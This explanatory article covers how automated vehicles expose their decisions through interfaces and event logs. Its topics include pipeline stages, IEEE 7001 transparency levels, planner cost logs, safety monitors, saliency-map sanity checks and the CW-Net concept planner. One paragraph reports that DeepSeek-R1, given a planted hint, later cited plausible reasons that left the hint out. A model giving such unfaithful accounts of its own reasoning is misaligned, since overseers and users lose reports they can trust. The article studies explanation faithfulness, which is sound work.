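# Interfaces and event logs that show how automated vehicles make decisions

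## What an automated vehicle decides while driving and who needs to see it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for some or all of a journey. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. As it drives, the ADS continually decides which lane to use, how fast to go and whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. People can learn about these decisions from an interface, which uses a screen, sounds or lights to show what the vehicle detects and is about to do, or from an event log, which stores data for someone to read afterwards. Both draw on the same running software, but neither reproduces everything that went into a decision.

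Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi market, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, and its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. State data show that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, converts to about 357,000 a week.

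On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred those Waymo cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. What the cars did is public, but why they did it is harder to tell from the roadside. A car that failed to detect the closure would need a different repair from one that detected it and planned a path through anyway, but the two look exactly alike to an observer.

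### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, toward a crossing 45 metres ahead. A woman on the pavement, two metres from the kerb, is walking toward the road. The numbers are invented, but the stages are typical.

The car first has to determine its own position, a step called localisation. Waymo maps each area in advance, down to kerbs and crosswalks, and matches live sensor data against the map, so its software has a crosswalk's location before any camera detects it.

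Perception then turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects. Cameras supply images, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed, including in rain and fog. Perception might list the woman as a pedestrian 45 metres ahead, moving toward the road at 1.4 metres per second.

Prediction forecasts where each object will go, and it usually produces several possibilities. Waymo's software generates many possible paths for every road user and treats a cyclist differently from a car. In this example, the woman may stop at the kerb, out of the car's way, or she may keep walking. If she keeps walking, she will be about 2.5 metres into the road when the car arrives in 3.2 seconds, and could well be in its lane. The software has to estimate how likely each possibility is.

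The planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point along it. To stop five metres short of the crossing, the car needs a steady deceleration of about 2.4 metres per second squared if it starts braking now. If it waits one second to see what the woman does, it needs about 3.7, which the passengers will feel. A reasonable compromise is to slow down a little and look again, because always braking early would mean repeatedly stopping for people who never meant to cross, and waiting for certainty would mean braking hard for those who do.

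Control carries out the trajectory. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance page for the car industry, divides control into longitudinal control, which regulates speed with the throttle and brake, and lateral control, which steers.

The car repeats all of this many times a second. Its decision to slow for the woman is a series of small revisions as her position and the forecast change, so anyone who later searches the log for a single moment of decision won't find one.

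If an automated vehicle brakes a second too late for a pedestrian, a bystander can't tell which part of the system failed. The perception system may have detected her late or classified her as a signpost. The prediction system may have rated her likely to wait. The planner may have given a good forecast too little weight, or the brakes may have been too weak to carry out a good plan.

Some developers train an end-to-end model that maps sensor data to a driving path, instead of building the stages separately. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that still produces objects and forecasts as intermediate outputs.

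### Who is supposed to be watching the road

A late brake may be the software's failure or a person's, depending on what kind of system was driving. The usual scale for classifying these systems comes from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the car may hold its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and it may well slow for the woman, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and brake if the car does not. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the entire driving task.

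At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help, but it only operates in set places and conditions. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are Level 4. Level 5 systems have no limits on place or conditions. Automatic emergency braking is not part of these levels. It acts only for a moment and, according to ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), such features do not "change the driver's role". A car that stops itself just before hitting a pedestrian is therefore not necessarily an automated vehicle.

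American crash reporting makes the same distinction. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which lists ADS and Level 2 driver assistance as separate categories. For designers, this distinction determines the purpose of the display. A Level 2 display serves a driver who is responsible at that moment, and it fails if it leaves the driver believing that the car will respond to a pedestrian when it won't. A robotaxi passenger has no driving duty, whatever the screen shows.

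A test vehicle with an ADS usually carries a safety operator, a trained person who watches the system and intervenes when needed. Waymo kept testing on freeways with such specialists after it paused driverless rides there. A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives the vehicle advice or authorisation without steering it, while in remote driving they steer it themselves. The chair of the committee responsible for the taxonomy told SAE (2021) that adding these two terms was among the more important changes in that year's revision. In an interview with Sataua, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said, "It is not autonomous driving." He prefers "highly automated", with many people behind the scenes, and thinks companies would earn better-judged trust by admitting that these people are involved.

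A full account of why a car pulled away from a crossing may have to include what a remote worker saw and answered, as well as what the software computed.

### Showing, explaining and recording

People use the word "transparency" for several things. A vehicle shows its state when its screen displays a person at the kerb or a light indicates that the automated driving system (ADS) is on. It explains an action when it notifies the passenger that it is slowing for a pedestrian. It keeps a record when it stores the detection, the speed and the brake command, each with a timestamp.

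A car can do any of these without the others. The screen may show the woman while the planner is braking for a van further on, so the passenger wrongly concludes that the car is braking for her. A log may record every brake command to the millisecond but not the reason for braking. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes this complaint about driverless cars that carried only an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of motion and driver inputs around a crash. Investigators could use the recorder to learn what went wrong but not why.

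*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the engineers and ethicists who drafted IEEE's transparency standard debated whether plain information, such as a log, is enough or whether the system should put it in context. Context helps a lay person, but it requires the system to interpret its own behaviour, which can introduce bias or error. A passenger can accept a rough summary, but an investigator wants the log entries behind it.

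### Seven people, seven deadlines

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who need explanations into end users, technical staff, and regulators together with insurers. This grouping is useful for a survey but coarse for design, because it puts a passenger in the same class as a driver who may have to take the wheel. The table below splits the groups by job, using the woman at the crossing as the example. The times are rough orders of magnitude and don't come from any standard.

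| Who | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Whether the system is on, whether the driver must act, and what the hazard is | At once, with time left to brake |
| Passenger | A sign that the car has detected her, and a reason if it stops or brakes oddly | Within seconds |
| Safety operator | What the software detects and intends next, early enough to override it | A second or less |
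| Remote assistant | A live view of the scene and the exact question the car cannot settle | Seconds to minutes, while the car waits |
| Engineer | The output of every stage, the raw sensor data and the software version | Hours to weeks |
| Investigator | An unaltered, time-ordered record from before the impact, including who or what was driving | Saved at once, read over days to months |
| Court | An account of that record which an expert can defend and the other side can test | Months to years |

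People following a drive as it happens need a different view from people studying it afterwards. A safety operator with a second to act can't use the engineer's view because it shows far too much. The passenger's screen is no use to an investigator because it leaves out most of what the software computed and may leave no record after the ride. Some information is useful both during and after a drive. Omeiza and Kunze suggest that a car could continuously transmit the error in its estimated position to an operations centre, where an alarm would prompt staff to have the car park safely if the error grew too large. An engineer could use the same data, if stored, to check a week later whether the car had been wrong about where the crossing was.

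The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) finds that explanation needs also vary with the driving operation and the level of automation. It is still unclear, according to the review, how best to produce explanations that adapt to these differences.

The investigator has the fewest other sources of evidence of the seven. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues retell the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. A young girl, Molly, is crossing a road alone when a self-driving vehicle with nobody in it hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. After an ordinary crash, an investigator can at least ask the driver. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) says the automated driving system in such a vehicle "could be the only witness". What the system detected is available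 as evidence only if someone arranged beforehand for it to be stored.

Courts are the last to see the evidence and depend on everybody before them. They must also decide who is responsible for the failure when several companies may have supplied parts of the system, which is why Omeiza, Webb and colleagues warn of responsibility gaps. Without a record that distinguishes a perception error from a brake fault, the parties can only argue from the physical damage, though such a record does not settle liability.

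### Putting levels on transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 is an attempt to make these needs testable. IEEE, the engineering institute, approved it as a general standard for autonomous systems, from vacuum cleaners to driverless cars, and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Winfield and colleagues, who belonged to the working group, believed it was the first attempt to write a standard on transparency. Their definition of transparency requires honest information that helps explain why the system acted or decided as it did, in a form that the person receiving it can understand.

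The standard names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, up to 5. Because transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption, every level is a concrete requirement, and an assessor only has to establish whether the system meets it. The wording of the levels below comes from Winfield and colleagues, who shortened the 2021 draft for robots.

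For users, Level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances. Level 3 is a "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech. A passenger who felt the car slow could press a button and learn that a pedestrian was approaching the crossing. Level 4 answers hypothetical questions, such as what the car would do if the pedestrian ran. A designer may offer one level without offering the one below it.

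For investigators they are cumulative, and they get steep:

- Level 1 asks for a device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident.
- Level 2 asks for a dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. At the crossing that means the camera and lidar data and the brake command.
- Level 3 adds the high-level decisions, such as "yield to pedestrian", in a log that follows an existing open or industry standard.
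- Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, for instance that the software expected her to enter the lane.
- Level 5 adds tools that help investigators visualise the log.

The biggest step is to Level 4, which requires reasons for the vehicle's decisions. A sensor log takes engineering effort but no new science. Reasons have to come from inside the control software, and according to the paper, the software's ordinary programming interface would not normally expose them. Level 3 has become easier for cars since the paper was written, because IEEE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023) gives makers a standard for time-stamped records of automated driving.

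IEEE 7001 does not specify which level a car should reach. A system complies if it meets Level 1 for a single group, so a driverless car with a good manual and no recorder could pass on the draft's terms. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without further detail would mislead, and they want makers to state a level for each group. An ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of level. In one worked example, they go no higher than Level 3 for investigators of a hospital cleaning robot because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither reason applies to a robotaxi, whose software comes largely from machine learning and which meets new situations every day. By the same logic, a robotaxi should also record the reasons for its decisions.

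Checking that a log exists is also much easier than checking that a stated reason is true. An assessor can press the "why" button and get a fluent answer without learning whether it gives the real cause of the braking. Neural networks make this harder, and the working group left open whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges.

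## Choosing which parts of the decision process to expose

A driverless vehicle may sit still at a green light because its software missed the signal, misread its colour, predicted that an approaching car would run a red light, or got all of this right and still made a bad decision. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) uses these possibilities to show how engineers at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, trace a fault. The engineers can check each possible cause only if the software produces an output for it and someone has arranged to display or store that output.

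A modular system has separate software for each stage of the decision process. It already produces intermediate outputs, because each stage needs the output of the one before it. The designer has to choose which ones to expose.

### What each stage can show

The table uses the woman at the crossing again.

| Output | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Object track (position, speed and heading over time) | Did the car detect her, and when? | Anything the car never detected |
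| Class probabilities (pedestrian 0.7, signpost 0.3) | What kind of object did the software classify her as? | What in the image led to those numbers |
| Predicted paths, each with a probability | Where did the software expect her to go? | Whether the forecast affected the plan |
| Candidate paths with their costs | What else could the car have done, and why did this path win? | Options the planner never generated, and errors in the inputs |
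| Safety-monitor verdict (allow or intervene) | Did a second system overrule the plan? | Why the planner proposed it |
| Final commands (steering, throttle, brake) | What did the software tell the car to do? | Every reason for doing it |

A log of tracks omits any object the car never detected, so a missed pedestrian looks the same as an empty pavement. Only the camera images or lidar data can distinguish the two, which is a reason to keep some raw data despite the space it takes.

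A display that shows only the most likely class hides the software's uncertainty. If the software assigns a woman a 0.51 probability of being a pedestrian and 0.49 of being a signpost, drawing a walking figure makes the car look certain. A tenth of a second later the probabilities may have swapped, and the software would then predict that she will stay still. An engineer needs both probabilities from every cycle.

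Showing only the most likely forecast can hide the reason for a car's behaviour. Suppose the software predicts that a pedestrian approaching the kerb will wait there with probability 0.8 and walk into the road with probability 0.2. A well-designed planner slows the car because she might walk into the road. If the passenger's screen shows only the most likely path, she appears to be about to stop, and the car seems to brake for no reason.

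Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, consider modular systems easier to explain and debug than end-to-end ones, but point out that errors pass from component to component and accumulate. If perception classifies the woman as a signpost, the forecast and the plan will both be wrong, although neither of those stages has malfunctioned. An engineer therefore looks for the earliest wrong value, and needs the outputs of all stages from the same cycle to find it. Often the engineer can't then find out why that value was wrong. Bagnell compares the software to a person who can say they thought the light was red but can't give much insight into why.

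### Reading a reason off the costs

Candidate paths with their costs come closest to a reason, because they include what the car decided against. Take a planner that scores each option as

cost = 100 × collision risk + discomfort + delay

and picks the lowest total. The car is coming up behind a stopped van. It can brake, or it can move into the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind. With invented numbers, the scores are:

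| Option | Collision risk | 100 × risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Change lane | 0.06 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Braking scores one point better overall than changing lane. Term by term, it is 5 points better on risk but 2 points worse on each of discomfort and delay. Risk is the only term that favours braking, so the car braked because changing lane was riskier.

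That explanation is true, but it leaves out how close the decision was. If r is the risk of changing lane, the two options tie when 100r + 1 = 6, which gives r = 0.05. At a risk of 0.04, changing lane would still be four times as risky as braking, but the planner would choose it because its total would fall to 5. The planner rejects the lane change only if the extra risk outweighs the 4 points it saves in comfort and time. A fuller explanation would add that the car would have changed lane if the risk had been below 5%.

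An engineer can also use the tie at 0.05 to judge how much to trust the choice. If the risk estimate is only accurate to within 0.02, the true value could be above or below 0.05. The choice also depends on the weight, which a developer set. If it were 80 instead of 100, both options would total 5.8. A log that stores only the totals, 6 and 7, omits the weight and the separate terms.

Logged costs cover only the options that the planner generated. If easing off earlier would have had a cost of 4 but was not among the candidates, the log shows a correct choice between two worse options. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a planner of this general type, a "Proposer-Ranker" that proposes a broad set of behaviours and then ranks them. An engineer investigating a bad decision by such a system needs the list of proposals as well as the ranking.

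### IGP2, a planner built to be read

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, a research planner built from named manoeuvres such as following a lane, changing lane, giving way and stopping. IGP2 first estimates where each nearby driver is heading. It compares two rewards for each possible goal: r̂, for the best route the driver could have taken, and r̄, for the route driven so far plus the best continuation. The likelihood of that goal is exp(r̄ − r̂).

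Suppose a driver ahead moves into the right-hand lane and slows down. This lowers the driver's reward by perhaps 2 points if the goal is to go straight on, but not if it is to turn off. The likelihood of this behaviour is e⁻², or about 0.14, for going straight on and 1 for turning off. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, turning off now has a probability of 0.88.

IGP2 then simulates 30 possible futures for its own car, drawing the other drivers' goals and paths at random according to these probabilities. The reward for each simulated drive is a weighted sum of driving time, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), the curvature of the path and the distance to the vehicle in front. IGP2 picks the manoeuvre with the highest reward.

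This readable structure did not make the car slow in simulation. At one junction IGP2 needed 7.24 seconds on average, compared with 12.89 for a cautious version that always waited for traffic with priority to pass. In a merging scenario the times were 10.83 and 16.78 seconds, and in a simple lane change they were almost equal. However, the tests favoured IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that it assumes real drivers use. IGP2 also replanned only once a second.

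Albrecht and colleagues also tried a version that kept only the most likely goal and path for each driver. When they made a simulated driver accelerate unexpectedly, that version collided in 2–3% of runs, while the full version had no collisions. The less likely forecasts affected what the car did, so they belong in the record too.

Passengers can't read IGP2's search directly, as an expert can. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes XAVI, which turns a finished search into sentences for them. XAVI subtracts the expected rewards of the action the passenger asks about from those of the action the car took, then sorts the differences by size. In the van example, this would put risk first. In one test, the car had changed lane to the left, and XAVI's explanation was that going straight on would probably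 have been slower because the vehicle ahead was probably moving right to exit.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI on only two scenarios, with ten runs of each, and say they can't claim it is totally faithful to IGP2 without a formal proof. They also found its causes too coarse. Depending on the starting positions, going straight on would have led to either a slower trip or a collision, and XAVI gave the same cause for both. The slower trip would have resulted from the other vehicle braking for its turn, and the collision from that vehicle cutting in. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) applies a later explanation method, CEMA, to the same planner.

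### Why end-to-end models lack these outputs

The simplest end-to-end model takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed commands. Developers train it to match a human driver's commands. The model computes millions of numbers between the images and the commands, and nothing in the training requires any of them to represent a pedestrian, a forecast or a collision risk. If the model brakes behind a van instead of changing lanes, an engineer has the brake command but no list of alternatives. The model may never have represented the lane change, so there may be no rejected option to compare with braking.

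Aurora built and tested undifferentiated models. If one fails to move at a green light, Bagnell says, engineers can only find more training data, retrain the model and hope. With a separate output for the colour of the light, they can test that output alone, without trying every combination of surrounding traffic. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, similarly told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Both companies are criticising rivals' designs, but those designs do lack the separate outputs.

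The label "end-to-end" now covers much more than the simplest form. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and find that many influential systems keep objects, maps or forecasts inside a model that developers train as a whole. Most research systems also output a planned path instead of direct commands. Software can check whether a path would hit something or leave the road before the car follows it. A steering command is harder to check because its effect depends on the car's speed and controller.

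Training everything together may lead the model to learn shortcuts. Guan and colleagues warn that it can rely too much on the car's own motion and too little on the cameras. Such a model might keep slowing mainly because it was already slowing, whatever its screen showed.

### Adding objects and maps back

The most common remedy is to give the model auxiliary outputs, which are extra outputs for things such as objects, lanes and free space. (Heatmaps, concept labels and written reasoning are other ways into a learned model, though none of them is automatically the real reason for an action.) *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the training objective for one such design, from Uber's former self-driving group:

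L = L_perception + β L_planning

The first term penalises errors in the extra outputs, the second penalises bad plans, and β sets the balance between them.

Extra outputs used in training are not always available when the car drives. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, which developers may drop after training, from an auxiliary interface, which remains visible during driving. Passengers and investigators can examine only the outputs shown through an interface.

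Training an end-to-end planner on object detection and a labelled overhead map does not appear to worsen its driving. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that the planner TransFuser scored 83.6 on planning with this training and 82.6 without it. The comparison does not measure the effects of producing these outputs while driving on the road, which Guan and colleagues expect to add delay and calibration work.

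Waymo's learned model produces intermediate outputs as the car drives, including a list of objects, and Waymo uses them to validate the car's decisions. The model's components also pass each other learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry more detail than the object list but have no readable meaning. A planner that receives both could respond to something in the embeddings that isn't in the object list, so even a complete and correct object list may not show why the car braked.

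Joint training can also distort the outputs. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), when one model learns to draw the map and plan the path together, it can correct a path that runs too close to a kerb by moving either the path or the kerb. If it moves the kerb, the displayed map matches the plan but both are wrong. The paper adds a training task to discourage this. Developers may not notice the problem, because they rarely check the intermediate maps in end-to-end models for correctness, according to *MAP* (2025).

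### Learned planners that score their options

Other designs bring back the list of candidates. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes an end-to-end planner that starts from paths the car could physically follow and learns to predict the cost of each one at each future moment, under each forecast of how the scene might develop. An engineer could therefore find out when a rejected path's cost became high and under which forecast. But the cost isn't divided into named parts like the risk, discomfort and delay in the van example, so an engineer couldn't use it to show that changing lane was riskier. The planner also blends low-cost candidates before making its final choice, so a log would have to include the blended paths.

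*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents RADP, a planner that gives a separate score for each of six named rules. RADP is a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a path by refining it repeatedly. Training penalises it for breaking rules on collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. Alongside every path, a small additional network outputs a "pressure" for each rule, which measures how steeply that rule's penalty would change if the path shifted slightly.

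On three test sets in the nuPlan simulator, training with the rules slightly lowered the overall driving score on one, from 82.70 to 81.37, and raised it on the other two, from 82.82 to 84.48 and from 68.94 to 70.62. Where the score fell, the car had fewer collisions but made less progress. The explanation network does not alter the path, and it added no measurable delay. A planning step took 245.50 milliseconds with the network and 251.05 without it. Calculating the pressures exactly would have raised that to 465.29 milliseconds, but the network picks the same strongest rule as the exact calculation only about 71% of the time.

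Even an exact pressure does not explain why the car braked. The planner is trained with the rules but does not use them on the road. The penalty is also close to zero for any path that satisfies a rule comfortably. RADP's collision rule requires a clearance of half a metre, plus 0.8 seconds of travel at the closing speed, plus the braking distance at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose the woman has stepped onto the crossing and the car brakes steadily at 2.4 metres per second squared, stopping five metres short of her. Its clearance exceeds the requirement by at least about 2.5 metres throughout, so the collision pressure would be almost zero, although she is the only reason the car is braking. The pressures are more useful to an engineer looking for paths that break or nearly break a rule than to a passenger who wants to know why the car braked.

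### Safety monitors as a source of explanations

A safety monitor is separate software that checks the planner's proposal before the car acts on it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that receives the car's state, the tracks of relevant objects and the proposed path, and returns either "allow" or "intervene". After an intervention, the car can switch to a fallback system that brings it to a low-risk state.

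If the monitor's rules are hand-written, each intervention comes with a reason, for example that the path would pass 0.6 metres from a pedestrian when the minimum is one metre. This works whether the path came from a modular planner or an end-to-end model. But it explains only the interventions. When the monitor allows a path, its output doesn't show why the planner chose it.

Several companies use such checks. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, places hand-coded rules around its learned modules to keep them from breaking basic driving rules. Aurora treats the clear parts of the traffic code as invariants, which its system must always follow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning and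 reasoning inspired by generative models, so some of its decisions may need explaining too. Waymo's post gives no figure for the delay the layer adds.

Published measurements of delay vary with what the monitor computes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) times its monitors against a planner that produces ten plans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each plan. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) reports negligible overhead for a monitor that enforces a speed limit and a safe following distance. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that the car will break a rule later on, which takes about 101 milliseconds per check. The paper suggests running the monitor once every ten control cycles, or every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 to 14 metres in that time, so this monitor can give early warnings but can't approve every path.

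Monitors also make mistakes, which an engineer cannot identify from a log of verdicts. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which the monitor intervenes with an object 22.4 metres ahead and the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second. Two entries later, with the object at 20.9 metres and the same closing speed, it allows the plan. Both verdicts are wrong. The first is hard to recognise as a false alarm, because a car that brakes and stays safe may have been safe anyway. To find out, an engineer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that false alarms also make the monitored system less available.

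A car with a backup safety system has at least two systems that can apply the brakes, and a passenger can't feel which one did. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test by the driverless-car company Motional in which a car detected a cyclist and stopped correctly. Displaying the concepts behind the experimental planner's decisions reduced driving capability by less than 1%, and the display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. The safety driver became more careful around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the backup system had done the braking. The message "stopping for cyclist" would have been accurate for a passenger, but an engineer could have taken it as evidence that the planner worked. To prevent that mistake, the log has to record which system issued each brake command.

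## Checking that an explanation gives the real reason

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it names factors that actually produced the decision. The message "slowing for pedestrian" may fit everything a passenger can see, but it is not faithful if the planner is braking for a van further on. Software can easily learn to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, because it learns from examples that people wrote or approved, and people approve of reasons they find persuasive.

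*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a general language model. Researchers planted a hint against Einstein in the model's reasoning text, and it then produced lists that left him out. When they asked why, its answer cited a focus on the 20th century and on later pioneers, which sounded plausible but omitted the hint. A car's "why" button could similarly mislead a passenger with a plausible explanation that leaves out the real reason.

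### Change the reason and see what happens

To test an explanation, an engineer changes the stated reason, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the action changes as expected. If the car slowed because of the woman at the crossing, removing her from the recording should make the same software plan to keep driving at about 50 km/h. If it still plans to slow to 30 km/h, the decision did not depend on her.

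The woman may still have been reason enough for the car to slow down, even if removing her changes nothing. If the traffic light was also red, the car would have stopped without her. To check, the engineer has to remove both the woman and the red light, then put them back one at a time.

Some models react to any change in their input, so a new path after an edit proves little by itself. As a control, the engineer should also change something that the explanation doesn't mention, such as a parked car on the far side of the road. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that generate written reasoning, applies the same principle to text, where the action should stay stable after an irrelevant edit.

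### Heatmaps and attention maps

A heatmap colours the parts of a camera image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If S is the model's score for braking and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

for every pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. Another, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps.

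Gradients only describe the effect of small changes. If the braking score is already close to its maximum, slightly dimming the pedestrian's pixels may not change it, and the saliency map will then be dark over the pedestrian even though the car is braking for them.

An attention map comes from inside a transformer, the type of network behind most recent language models and many driving models. A transformer gives each patch of the image a weight

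wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ measures how well patch j matches the network's current query. The weights add up to 1. The network multiplies the content of each patch by its weight and adds up the results. An attention map displays the weights but not the content. Suppose a pedestrian's patch has a weight of 0.8 and a van's patch has 0.2, but the content of the pedestrian's patch is worth 0.1 to the braking score and the content of the van's patch is worth 2. The pedestrian then contributes 0.08 and the van 0.4. The map is brightest over the pedestrian, although the van contributes five times as much to the braking.

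In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look quite different from the originals. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn. Some heatmap methods depended on neither the model nor the data. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model.

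*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Several produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed markedly as the weights became random, while the outline of a bird stayed visible in the version that multiplies gradients by pixel values. The outline stayed because the multiplication copies the picture into the map.

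Some later methods do better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports two that pass both the random-weight check and a test called remove-and-retrain. In that test, researchers delete from the training images the pixels that the map marks as most important, then train a new classifier on what is left. The new classifier's accuracy should drop sharply, and it did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's maps also changed a great deal under the random-weight check.

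These results all come from image classifiers, and the textbook treats the checks as a minimum that any method should meet. A heatmap that passes depends on what the model has learned, but its brightest region may not be what made the car brake. Remove-and-retrain doesn't settle that, because it trains a new network. It measures whether the marked pixels contain useful information, which the original network may not have used. A heatmap is most useful to an engineer as a suggestion of what to remove in the basic test.

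### CW-Net and its named concepts

A developer can also build the explanation into the planner, so that the decision has to pass through it. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), from MIT and Motional, works this way. Its display led a safety driver to be more careful around a cyclist.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing planner trained on 80 hours of human driving. The planner receives the detected objects, the map and the route, and generates a set of candidate paths. It encodes each path, together with the scene, as a list of numbers zᵢ that people can't interpret. A final layer converts zᵢ into a reward for how human-like the path is, and the planner picks the path with the highest reward.

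CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones. A concept classifier C converts zᵢ into probabilities for named situations, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A new reward layer R′ then scores the path from those probabilities alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The researchers trained the classifier on labelled scenes and trained the reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

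The concepts therefore do feed the planner's decision, because the reward layer receives nothing else. This is an advantage over a heatmap, but the concepts' labels may still be poor descriptions of what the values represent. In the 2024 version, the classifier caught on average 77% of the true cases of a concept (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). Driving is almost unchanged even though the values are such unreliable signs of a cyclist or a stopped vehicle, so they may also be carrying other information. An MIT News article on a different concept-based method calls this problem information leakage.

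According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net was trained on 130 million labelled scenes, which lets it identify concepts accurately. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the validation results published with the final paper include classification errors.

### What happened on the test track

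In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same speed and concept readings. Kenny and colleagues call the explanation faithful, even though it was wrong about the road, because the planner had matched the scene to training examples with a stopped vehicle. CW-Net can't show why the planner made that match.

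Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation but did not test CW-Net's. A more direct test would set the "approaching stopped vehicle" value close to zero, recalculate the rewards and check whether the planner picks a path that keeps moving. The design makes this easy because an engineer only has to rerun the last layer.

In another test, the car stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the probability shown for that concept fell and the car set off. This is weaker evidence that the display gave the real reason, because moving the car changed its whole surroundings and the team was using a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and were not used in its decision.

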